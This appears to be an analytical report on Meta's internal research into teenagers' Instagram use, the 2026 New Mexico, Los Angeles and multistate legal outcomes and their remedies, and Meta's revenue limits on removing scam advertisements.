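| 2023 | 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | On Instagram, nearly 40% of the young reported using it without paying attention to their use, and 20% felt poorly able to control it |

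Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, received the 2018 results directly. Meta published the 3.1% figure for severe problems but described it as an upper bound. The school districts' lawyers call that description false because it leaves out the 55% with mild problems. Meta had a fair case for publishing the severe figure, since a category that covers more than half of all users is a poor measure of illness. Calling 3.1% an upper bound is harder to defend, and Meta did not publish the 12.5% it found a year later. The researchers had changed the questions by then, so the rise does not show that the problem had quadrupled.

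The 2018 and 2019 surveys of problematic use covered Facebook users in general, so they provide little evidence about teenagers on Instagram. In the survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 41% of those who had felt unattractive said the feeling began on Instagram, as did 6% of those who had wanted to kill themselves. These are percentages of the teenagers who had each feeling, not of all teenagers surveyed, and teenagers may be wrong about where a feeling began.

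The 2022 figures are based on behaviour rather than memory, so they are more reliable about what teenagers did but less informative about how they felt. Among teenagers who spent at least 25 minutes on the app late every night, over a third of that use came in sessions that began within five minutes of a notification. Instagram could have stopped sending notifications at night without changing its ranking.

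### Project Daisy

In 2019 Instagram began testing Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts to reduce social comparison. Users could still see the count on their own posts. Because Meta tested the change on random groups of users, the project produced much better evidence than the surveys.

Users with hidden counts compared likes less often, and the effect was statistically significant for teenagers and adults. Internal researchers concluded that Daisy made people less likely to feel worse about themselves. But time spent fell by 0.29%, and revenue fell by about 1%, plus or minus 0.9 points. Instagram's revenue was $51.4 billion in 2022, so a 1% drop would have been roughly $500 million a year, with a range of about $50 million to $1 billion. Users also complained that they could no longer tell which posts were popular.

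In March 2020 the researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, but they called it "a judgment call" because the results did not strongly support a launch. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where older users cared little about likes and teenagers made up only about 5% of users. After a review with Zuckerberg that February, a staff member wrote that Instagram would "need stronger evidence" that Daisy mattered. Zuckerberg thought there was "something nice" about not counting likes, but he was "unconvinced" that a full launch would be positive.

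Instagram released Daisy in May 2021 as an option that was off by default. At first, 0.72% of users turned it on. Among young users, the share reached 3.48% between January 2023 and March 2025. If the feature helped every teenager equally, that uptake would deliver about a thirtieth of the benefit of having it on by default with nobody switching it off. Instagram said at the time that some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying, so it was giving them a choice. That is a good reason to offer a setting, but it does not explain why the setting is off by default.

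Daisy changed how posts were displayed but not how they were ranked, so it was a modest test of Meta's willingness to give up engagement. The company had measured both a benefit and a downside, and the decision reached the chief executive. One of the staff who had worked on Daisy wrote that if it could not launch with so much research and publicity behind it, no broad change for well-being was likely to. Zuckerberg's doubt was not absurd, because the record doesn't show how large the benefit to users was, and a statistically significant result can be tiny.

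### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment to find out how its apps affected people. Working with the survey company Nielsen, it would ask a random group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using the apps as usual. Meta's staff considered the design much better than most outside research, which could often show only that heavy users were unhappier.

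In pilot tests in 2020, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and internally attributed the results to the "existing media narrative around the company". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told reporters that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

The objection has some merit, because participants in this kind of experiment always know they have given up Facebook. Those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But the researchers knew this when they designed the experiment, and they could have tested the objection by checking whether only people who already thought badly of Facebook improved. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, asked at the time whether the whole effect could really be due to the media. Another employee feared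 that if the results were bad and leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had hidden its own research.

The pilot gave causal evidence about the effects of a week without Facebook, based on what participants reported about themselves. Insurance Journal and the lawyers both describe it as causal evidence of harm, but neither gives the size of the effect or says the participants were teenagers, so the pilot cannot settle how Instagram affects a 14-year-old. Still, stopping a study because its first results might be biased is a poor way to resolve doubt.

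In December 2020, the company answered "No" to a written question from senators about whether it could determine if more use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. The pilot did not contradict this answer, because it was not a study of teenage girls. But a 2019 presentation had reported that young people openly blamed Instagram for increased anxiety and depression, which the senators would surely have wanted to know.

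After the *Wall Street Journal* published some of the teenage research in September 2021, Meta released the slides with annotations that played down their conclusions. The researcher behind the survey of 13- to 17-year-olds said in a deposition that the annotations made it sound "like I was just guessing". In an email that September, Zuckerberg raised the possibility of changing the company's approach to research on social issues. Meta continued such research, and in 2023 it began to follow 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, although only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute over the study. One employee asked colleagues not to give the study a catchy acronym, because that would make it sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

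### Optional tools

Meta usually responded to evidence of overuse by giving people tools to control it. In 2021 it developed Take a Break, which prompts users to stop after 20 minutes. Staff knew it would work best if it was on by default, because most people never open their settings. They wanted to test that version on new teenage users but could not. Leaders regarded a protective default as a "one-way door", because switching it off later would look bad. A planning document also ruled out any version that materially reduced growth, engagement or revenue.

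This rule was stricter than the one that held back Daisy because it prevented the experiment itself, so nobody could learn what drawbacks a default would have or how much it would help. Such a rule also gives a company that fears criticism a reason to avoid finding out whether a safety feature works.

Instagram launched its Take a Break reminders as an option, and 0.45% of users adopted them. Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Together, these figures mean that about four users in a thousand had the reminders. Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, came out in 2023, six years after staff first proposed something similar. Only 0.26% of Instagram users turned it on. A former employee who helped develop Quiet Mode testified that worries about growth and usage had led to a weaker version.

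Stone called Meta's safety work "broadly effective" and said that for over a decade the company had listened to parents and "made real changes to protect teens". The best example is Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced in September 2024. They make teenagers' accounts private and silence notifications overnight by default, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. This substantial change undercuts the earlier argument that protective defaults were too risky to try. However, it restricts contact and overnight notifications without addressing what the ranking system is designed to increase. For problems with recommendations, Mosseri has pointed to Instagram's "recommendations reset", which users also have to find for themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that he acknowledged unwanted recommendations, such as posts about babies shown to a woman after a miscarriage, and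 cited the reset as a solution.

### What the New Mexico court held that Meta knew

A judge found in August 2026 that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these features "were and are harmful to teenagers". Much of the evidence came from Meta's own presentations. One from May 2020, "Teen Fundamentals", drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of the company's studies. It explained that teenagers are very vulnerable to novelty and reward because the part of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight is still immature. It also had a diagram with arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.

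Witnesses also described a 2018 internal report that classed autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". The court took this as proof that Meta knew of the problem by then. The report is strong evidence that some Meta researchers knew, but it does not show when executives learned of the problem.

Arturo Béjar told the court about a different harm. He ran an engineering team responsible for user protection at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He testified that the product is very good at matching people with whatever interests them, and that it would do so just as well for a user interested in young girls. Meta's own tests in June 2019 supported him. Users who followed children's accounts received recommendations for similar accounts, and 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers"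 (adults who seek out children for abuse) were teenagers. Recognising this harm does not require a theory of adolescent psychology. The system predicts whom a user will want to follow without distinguishing between the reasons for wanting to.

The court also considered what else the ranking could have optimised. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, said that Meta could:

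- give safety and well-being a larger place in the formula, or optimise for educational goals;
- ask users more often what they value;
- rely less on impulsive signals such as what someone pauses to watch;
- measure value over the long run instead of in very short experiments.

Narayanan argued that the algorithm improves at whatever it optimises, so with the same data it "could get better at these integrity goals". The judge accepted that maximising engagement was not the only possible design, but the judgment gives no estimate of what the alternatives would have cost. Meta's staff had suggested some alternatives themselves. In 2020 researchers reported that teenagers complained "bitterly" about the lack of a chronological feed, and that many named this as the one thing they would change about Instagram. A researcher who proposed such a feed testified that colleagues laughed and told her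 it would lower engagement.

### The dispute over harm to adolescents

The largest claim against Meta is that its apps have helped cause a rise in mental illness among young people. In New Mexico, major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments feel less lonely and depressed when they cut down. The state's other main witness on this, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has a mental health problem that would not exist without social media. He estimated that this group makes up 21% of those that age with any mental health problem.

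Ward drew on published research and a 2023 survey of students, adjusting the survey results for the other influences it recorded. A one-time survey cannot show on its own whether social media made teenagers unhappy or they turned to it because they were already unhappy. Meta's experts Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness, and researchers at Oxford and the University of California, Irvine, among others, have found little evidence of a link. Other possible causes of the trend include poverty, isolation and fear of gun violence. Meta's internal evidence was also mixed. According to a 2018 document listed by Tech Oversight Project, Facebook use was associated with lower well-being, but the effect reversed when researchers followed people over time.

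The judge found the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. That is a sensible way to decide a civil case, but it does not settle the scientific argument. Ward's estimate also covers social media as a whole, so nobody can calculate Meta's share of the damage from his figures. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram.

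Most of the case for lock-in holds even if Meta's experts are right. Lock-in requires that staff have evidence of harm, and more social comparison, lost sleep, or an adult stranger's access to a child is a harm whether or not it leads to a diagnosis. A randomised test measured Daisy's effect on social comparison. The late-night figures describe what teenagers did, and Meta's own records show the recommendations to groomers. The goals for teenagers' time and the refusals to test or launch alternatives are part of the company's history, on which psychologists have no special authority.

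The scientific dispute matters for judging how serious the harm was and how severely to judge the people who accepted it. If social media causes a fifth of mental health problems among the young, giving up 1% of revenue to hide likes was a trivial price. If it has almost no effect on most teenagers, Zuckerberg's caution over Daisy looks more like ordinary commercial judgement. The dispute also matters for choosing remedies, because a different ranking target could reduce comparison and late nights without lowering the rate of depression. Meta was unusually well placed to reduce the uncertainty because it had access to both the users and their activity data. The month-long experiment it abandoned after the Mercury pilot was a serious attempt to do so.

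## The 2026 judgments and settlement against Meta

Courts in Los Angeles, New Mexico and Oakland considered evidence about Meta and teenagers in 2026. The resulting judgments and settlement will cost the company billions of dollars and restrict like counts, notifications and the hours teenagers spend on its apps. None of them requires Meta to change what its ranking system is designed to maximise. The Los Angeles jury could only award money, the New Mexico judge thought the law prevented him from ordering such a change, and the states that settled in Oakland obtained an optional alternative feed.

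### The Los Angeles verdict

In March a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million. This was the trial in which a lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about Instagram's milestones for daily use. The verdict is under appeal.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion, or $6 million about every quarter of an hour, so it could pay the whole award without changing its products. The verdict matters more as a guide to other cases. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from an American privacy group, refers to thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts. Two thousand awards of this size would total $12 billion, although Meta would win some cases and share the cost of some others with other companies. That prospect gives Meta a reason to reduce harm, but also to add warnings and parental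 controls that would impress a jury without affecting the ranking.

### New Mexico's penalties and the finding of nuisance

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the case produced two decisions. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who would not have used the platform if they had been properly informed of the risks. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, the jury found 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

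This verdict punished Meta for what it told people about its products. A company could keep the same ranking and avoid a similar penalty by describing the risks accurately.

The state's other claim, public nuisance, concerned the products themselves. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole public, and courts have long applied the doctrine to polluted water, smoking junkyards and the like. The state's nuisance statute also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard this claim without a jury in May and ruled on 6 August.

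Meta's lawyers compared the company to a factory. They argued that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions and repair the existing harm, but may not order it to close or change what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against them, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. The harm was public because schools, hospitals and the police had to deal with it.

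Biedscheid held that the platforms create a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety. Meta objected that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more. He replied that a polluter is still liable when others pollute too, and that educators had named Instagram their largest source of problems.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund. Of that, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and evaluation. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer plan would pay for harms that do not exist yet. He also reduced the amount to reflect other companies' responsibility and refused to include money for new hospitals or clinics.

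The penalties and the fund total $942 million. This is less than two days of Meta's revenue, but a large sum for one small state. Meta had about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024, so the total is about $4,800 per user. That is more than 13 times Meta's own estimates of a young user's lifetime value.

### What Meta must change in New Mexico

The order covers Facebook and Instagram for five years. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must:

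- stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours in term time, except for messages from people they are connected with and urgent alerts;
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them;
- limit use to 90 hours a month across the two apps;
- keep Instagram accounts private by default, and never recommend any under-18's account to an adult who is not already connected to it;
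- prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with them.

Meta must also improve its age checks, delete the accounts of children under 13, and have a person review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. It must raise its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5% by the end of the five years. Biedscheid took many of the measures from Meta's own proposals. Meta may not weaken the protections unless the state or the court agrees.

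Hiding like counts by default is the change that Meta declined to make after Project Daisy.

The 90-hour monthly limit averages three hours a day. Instagram's internal milestone for average use in 2026 was 46 minutes a day, so most teenagers will probably never reach the limit. But it should affect the heaviest users a great deal. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month, and would have to give up at least 55 of those hours.

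Under a limit of this kind, ranking the feed to be more compelling cannot add to the monthly total of a teenager who would use all 90 hours anyway. But a teenager who spends 46 minutes a day is well under the limit, so an extra minute is worth as much to Meta as it was before.

The ban on recommending teenagers to unconnected adults comes closer to changing an algorithm. In 2020 a Meta employee wrote that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. Biedscheid thought recommended connections between adults and adolescents did the most harm in cases of exploitation. His order makes Meta exclude these recommendations however much engagement they would bring, but it does not change what the system maximises when it chooses among the rest.

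### Why the judge left the ranking alone

Biedscheid granted "no abatement relief" for the algorithms that choose posts and videos. He had agreed that their recommendations could trap teenagers in harmful feedback loops, and that Meta could optimise for something other than engagement, but he saw practical and legal obstacles to ordering Meta to do so.

Meta was the only competitor before the court, but autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations are standard across the industry. Biedscheid feared that restricting them at Meta alone would damage the company unreasonably. In discussing age checks, he also predicted that strict rules for Meta would send users to other platforms. This is a serious objection to any remedy that makes an app much less attractive, but a weaker one to a ranking change that would reduce engagement only slightly.

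He also found the state's requests about algorithms "vague and aspirational", and thought granting them would be like putting the factory into receivership. Another state could avoid this problem by asking for changes a court can check, such as removing predictions of viewing time from the formula for teenagers, or keeping a holdout group on a different ranking and reporting the effects on late-night use.

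The legal obstacle is harder to remove. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment protects the website's own decisions about what to publish. Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not block the nuisance claim, because the claim concerned Meta's design and not its users' posts. But he thought an order to change the algorithms would probably violate both laws, because it would directly alter how Meta displays users' posts.

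He therefore separated features by how closely they were tied to content. He could restrict notifications, which can arrive when the app is closed, and like counts, which are numbers that Meta adds to posts. Autoplay, infinite scroll and ranking are more closely tied to content because they affect which posts people see and how they see them. Under this approach, the features that most directly serve the engagement target are the hardest for a court to change.

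The judge's two uses of Section 230 are hard to reconcile. To explain why it did not protect Meta from the claim, he cited *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a federal appeals court treated TikTok's algorithm as the company's own expression. If that is correct, Section 230 should not protect the ranking from a court order either. The company would still have a defence, because treating the ranking as its own expression strengthens its First Amendment objection. If a ranking system merely passes on what other people have written, that objection is weaker, but the company can rely more on Section 230.

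The Supreme Court has left some room for a narrower remedy. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a feed that applies a platform's own content standards as expression, but did not decide whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is also expression. Meta's ranking predicts clicks and also demotes material the company considers harmful, so it combines the two. A rule that removed some behavioural predictions and left Meta's content standards alone would therefore have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than an order to promote healthier posts.

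Biedscheid would not order Meta to stop ranking for engagement and relied on user education instead. Meta must show new users under 18 an information screen every day for their first 30 days. The screens may cover subjects such as "rabbit holing", in which a feed keeps returning to one kind of content, and how to reset the algorithm. A 13-year-old who doesn't like what the ranking produces therefore has to know how to correct it.

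### No monitor in New Mexico

The state also asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because the request did not specify what the monitor would measure or what would count as compliance. He wrote that a factory monitor checks known pollutants against set limits, whereas this one would have chosen the pollutants, set the limits and perhaps decided what the factory should make. He preferred requirements specific enough for the state to enforce in court, but left open the possibility of later appointing a monitor for any requirement that keeps causing disputes.

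Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year in public court filings. Fixed rules make it easy to show that a notification sent at midnight is a violation. They are less useful if Meta introduces a new feature that keeps teenagers awake another way.

The five years began with the order. They stop running during any appeal, provided that Meta posts a bond.

### What the states' settlement costs

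A federal trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland in mid-August. The parties settled after jurors had heard from two whistleblowers and Adam Mosseri had just begun testifying, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned the parties about the terms on 26 August. She approved the settlement for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Meta denied the allegations.

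Published totals differ mainly because some include Texas, which made its own agreement. The multistate settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The legal scholar Clay Calvert gives a combined total of about $18 billion for the two agreements in AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). News From The States lists $12.7 billion as certain and $5.3 billion as contingent, which also adds up to $18 billion. Its figures therefore probably include Texas, whose share would then be about $0.9 billion.

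| | Guaranteed | Contingent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate settlement | $12.0 billion | $5.1 billion | $17.1 billion |
| With Texas | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18.0 billion |

The guaranteed $12 billion equals about three weeks of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the full $17.1 billion about a month. Meta will pay in annual instalments, which lightens the burden, and tax deductions may lighten it further. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* cites a section of the tax code that lets companies deduct some payments for restitution or for complying with the law. If all $12 billion qualified, Meta would save about $2.5 billion at the 21% federal rate.

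AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* notes the criticism that Meta is paying too little for a company of its market value. The New Mexico case gives this some support. The state has about 0.6% of the country's population, so awards of the same size per resident nationwide would total roughly $150 billion. Meta would surely have won in some states and appealed in others, and a settlement should cost less than losing every case, but $12 billion is still a large discount from that total.

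Meta had earlier rejected Daisy, a proposal to hide like counts for everyone on Instagram. The company's own experiment suggested that Daisy would have cost Instagram around $500 million a year, so the settlement's guaranteed payments would have covered that loss for 24 years. Daisy alone would not have prevented these lawsuits, but the comparison suggests that Meta underestimated the cost of refusing such changes.

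The payments do not depend on how much time teenagers spend on the apps, so an extra minute of use is worth as much to Meta as before. Any change to Meta's incentives has to come from the other terms.

### Default limits and an optional feed

Facebook and Instagram will block teenagers by default after two hours of use a day, a limit a third lower than New Mexico's. Meta must also restrict access at night, mute notifications, hide like and reaction counts by default, and bar some filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Within a year, it must start distinguishing between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, also mentioned limits during school hours.

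These defaults could affect far more teenagers than Instagram's earlier optional tools did. Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but worried that teenagers might get around the parental controls. She also asked what would happen to teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise their accounts.

Only one of the reported terms offers teenagers a different ranking. It requires Meta to let them switch to an unpersonalised chronological feed, which many teenagers had told Instagram's researchers they wanted.

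Making the chronological feed optional greatly limits its effect. In the company's 2020 experiment, a roughly chronological feed reduced time on Instagram by 10%. If teenagers respond the same way, their total time will fall by 0.1% if 1% of them switch, and by only 2% if 20% do. Uptake may be higher than it was for Take a Break, since many wanted it.

Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, made a similar objection. She told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and leaves in place "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it does not address infinite scroll. Biedscheid had also declined to order changes to these algorithms or to infinite scroll. But the states were negotiating, and a company can agree to changes that a court might have no power to impose.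 The states could have asked for a non-personalised feed by default, and may have done so without success.

### The clause on TikTok, YouTube and Snap

Biedscheid had worried about restricting one company while its rivals stayed free. The settlement tries to solve this problem by linking some of Meta's duties to what its competitors do:

1. Meta begins with the two-hour limit and the first set of night restrictions, and owes only the guaranteed money.
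2. The second phase depends on "industry-wide adoption". TikTok, YouTube and Snap must come under equivalent duties towards teenagers and take on comparable payments. They can do this by settling with the states, by coming under a state or federal law with equivalent rules, or by complying voluntarily in a way that can be verified.
3. Meta then has to block access for more of the night and lower its daily limit. News From The States describes the limit for the other companies as one hour, so Meta's would presumably fall to one hour too.
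4. Meta also owes the contingent payments.
5. A successful new app can undo the condition. The app must work in a similar way, have at least 5 million teenage users, and hold them for at least 30 minutes a day over four consecutive months.

Accounts differ on whether the condition covers Snap. Bansal and Hendrix include it, but Meta's open letter and News From The States mention only TikTok and YouTube, each of which would have to pay about $5.3 billion. Under a separate provision, a state that gives a rival a better deal on comparable claims must give Meta the same treatment. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, all the others receive them within 30 days.

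This arrangement is weak because the promises Meta and the states make to each other give TikTok and YouTube little reason to join. Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and three on TikTok. If Meta alone imposes a two-hour limit, the teenager may spend the third hour on TikTok instead, bringing TikTok's total to four. If both companies impose a one-hour limit, TikTok's total falls to one. By joining, TikTok would lose three hours of this teenager's day and also pay billions of dollars.

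Lawsuits and new laws could change it. Calvert told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement offers Google and TikTok "a clear off-ramp" from suits by state attorneys general, but that the companies might dislike the design changes or the price. The clause also gives the states a financial reason to pursue them, because states that succeed would collect from the rivals and receive about $5 billion more from Meta.

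Within hours of the settlement, Meta published a letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. "We cannot do it alone", Meta wrote, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. If the whole industry adopted the measures, Meta would lose money and teenagers' time, but its competitors would not be able to benefit from its restrictions.

AEI reported that critics called the arrangement "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta had helped write rules that would burden its competitors. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, agreed that the industry needed a common standard but asked why it had taken a courtroom to get Meta to accept one.

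Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the contingent payments would come due. AEI describes Meta as withholding the money until Google and TikTok act, which AEI thinks may not happen. If they don't act, Meta keeps the $5 billion and the looser limits for teenagers stay in place. The provision on new apps has the same drawback, because Meta could relax its protections in response to a popular new app even if its own apps were as harmful as before.

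### An auditor with confidential findings

The settlement provides for the independent oversight that Biedscheid refused. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an outside auditor. The auditor can examine Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

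Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, welcomed the independent checks. But he told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents could not use them to judge whether the apps were safe. In New Mexico, the public can read the reports, but Meta writes them itself.

The auditor checks whether Meta carries out the agreed terms. A feed that still maximises engagement within two hours a day does not breach those terms. Arturo Béjar, who had testified at the Oakland trial and in New Mexico, wanted "effectiveness obligations" instead, under which independent researchers would measure the harm young people experience and Meta would have to reduce it.

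Béjar's proposal would come much closer to changing the target. A binding limit on independently measured harm would remove both reasons for neglecting harm in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which are that harm is poorly measured and that it costs the company nothing. Meta would still decide how to rank posts. But Meta could try to game the new metric, so it could not be allowed to run the survey itself.

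### Arguments over the settlement

Supporters can point out that the states obtained a lot without waiting years for appeals. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) promises changes "within months". New Hampshire called the changes more significant than anything a court had previously ordered, in a statement carried by City of Rochester, New Hampshire's *State of NH Announces Largest Social Media Settlement in History*. That is fair for the time limits and the optional feed, which go further than New Mexico's order. The money can also pay for crisis lines, after-school programmes and youth mental health services.

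Others see the settlement as a beginning. Andrea Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts, called it "a floor" and urged state lawmakers to make its protections permanent for the whole industry, according to CommonWealth Beacon (2026). Meta's obligations expire after ten years, and without legislation the company could then remove the protections. EPIC wanted action on the data practices behind the harms. The settlement does not resolve the lawsuits by individuals and school districts, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, predicted that it would not stop them.

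The free-speech objection is more fundamental. Critics cited by AEI argue that "the government could never legislate" some of the changes, because a statute requiring them would violate the First Amendment. On this view, attorneys general should not use the threat of enormous damages to make a company accept rules that legislators may not enact. The same reasoning applies to damages awarded by juries. Newspapers and television channels have always tried to hold people's attention, and a company that must pay damages because its feed was too engaging may remove lawful material to protect itself. Age checks can also make it harder for adults to use the apps anonymously.

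Meta had expert lawyers when it agreed to these terms, and it could have continued the trial. This partly answers the objection, though a company facing many trials at once may settle even if it thinks the law is on its side. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, went further, saying Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design, but a settlement in which the company denies wrongdoing hardly proves this.

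The objection is stronger against some remedies than others. Silencing a phone at midnight or hiding a like count leaves every post available. A time limit treats all opinions alike, but it stops a 16-year-old from reading any of them on Instagram after the second hour. Government control of ranking would be the most dangerous remedy, because officials who set the weights could push down their critics' posts. Facebook's dispute over whether its "hate bait" tool would mainly affect right-wing publishers shows how quickly a technical adjustment can become political. A rule that only limited the use of engagement predictions would carry less of this risk than one that specified what Meta must promote, though it would still change which posts people see first.

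## Meta's advertising system and the revenue cap on removing scams

Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. In late 2024 its staff estimated that a tenth of that year's revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They compared the fines Meta could expect with what it earned from scams, and managers capped how much revenue the enforcement team's actions could cost the company. Reuters reported this in November 2025, based on internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article and its follow-ups. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view.

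### How the auction treats a suspected fraudster

Businesses bid for each of Meta's ad spaces in an automated auction. The system tries to match ads to a user's interests, so someone who clicks on one scam will probably see more of them. Before the bidding, a model estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if the estimate is at least 95%. Below that, it lets likely scammers stay but makes them pay more to win, which it calls "penalty bids". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the case in its database of AI incidents because of these automated predictions (*Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads*, 2025).

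The 95% cut-off implies a judgement about mistakes. If the model's estimates are accurate, 100 advertisers who each score 90% include about 90 fraudsters, and Meta bans none of them. Let L be the harm of leaving one fraudster in place and W the harm of banning one honest business. If a ban were the only remedy, the best cut-off p would satisfy

p × L = (1 − p) × W

Requiring 95% certainty of fraud before banning an advertiser would make sense only if Meta considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook, so a high cut-off is not absurd. But Meta could have asked suspicious advertisers to prove their identity, which an honest shop can do.

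Penalty bids can raise or lower Meta's income. As a simplified example, suppose the auction scores each ad by multiplying its bid per click by its chance of a click, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. A shop that bids $1 with a 2% chance of a click scores 2 cents, and a scammer that bids $3 with a 1.5% chance scores 4.5 cents.

| Penalty | Scammer's score | Winner | Meta earns per showing |
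|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 cents | Scammer | 2 cents |
| Score halved | 2.25 cents | Scammer | 4 cents |
| Score cut to a third | 1.5 cents | Shop | 1.5 cents |

Under the milder penalty, Meta earns twice as much from a scam that still reaches the user. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, the penalties helped overall but did not protect users from scammers who could afford the higher price.

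Meta also tolerated more strikes from advertisers who spent more. It blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Meta could have counted strikes per advertisement to allow for the additional mistaken flags that large advertisers attract by running more advertisements.

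### What Meta knew

In 2022 staff noted a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection, and Meta classed scam advertisements as a low-severity problem. By late 2024 it had much more precise estimates:

- Advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.
- Users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud.
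- These higher-risk advertisements earned about $7 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

In May 2025 safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later found a lower figure, but he declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such advertisements so far in 2025.

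The 58% fall in user reports could reflect fewer scams, which would be a large improvement, but it could also reflect users deciding that reporting isn't worthwhile. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which might have discouraged users from reporting again. The rough revenue estimate may be too high, but publishing the corrected figure would have answered the criticism more directly.

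### A guardrail that protected revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Meta's revenue for those six months was $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge urged caution, writing, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

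Meta earned about $3.5 billion from higher-risk scam advertisements in six months. If the team removed only these and nothing replaced them, it would reach the revenue cap after removing 3.9% of them. In practice, another advertiser usually fills the space, so Meta loses only the difference in price. If replacements recovered 80% of the revenue, the team could remove about 19%. The cap also covered honest advertisements blocked by mistake, which reduced how many scams the team could remove.

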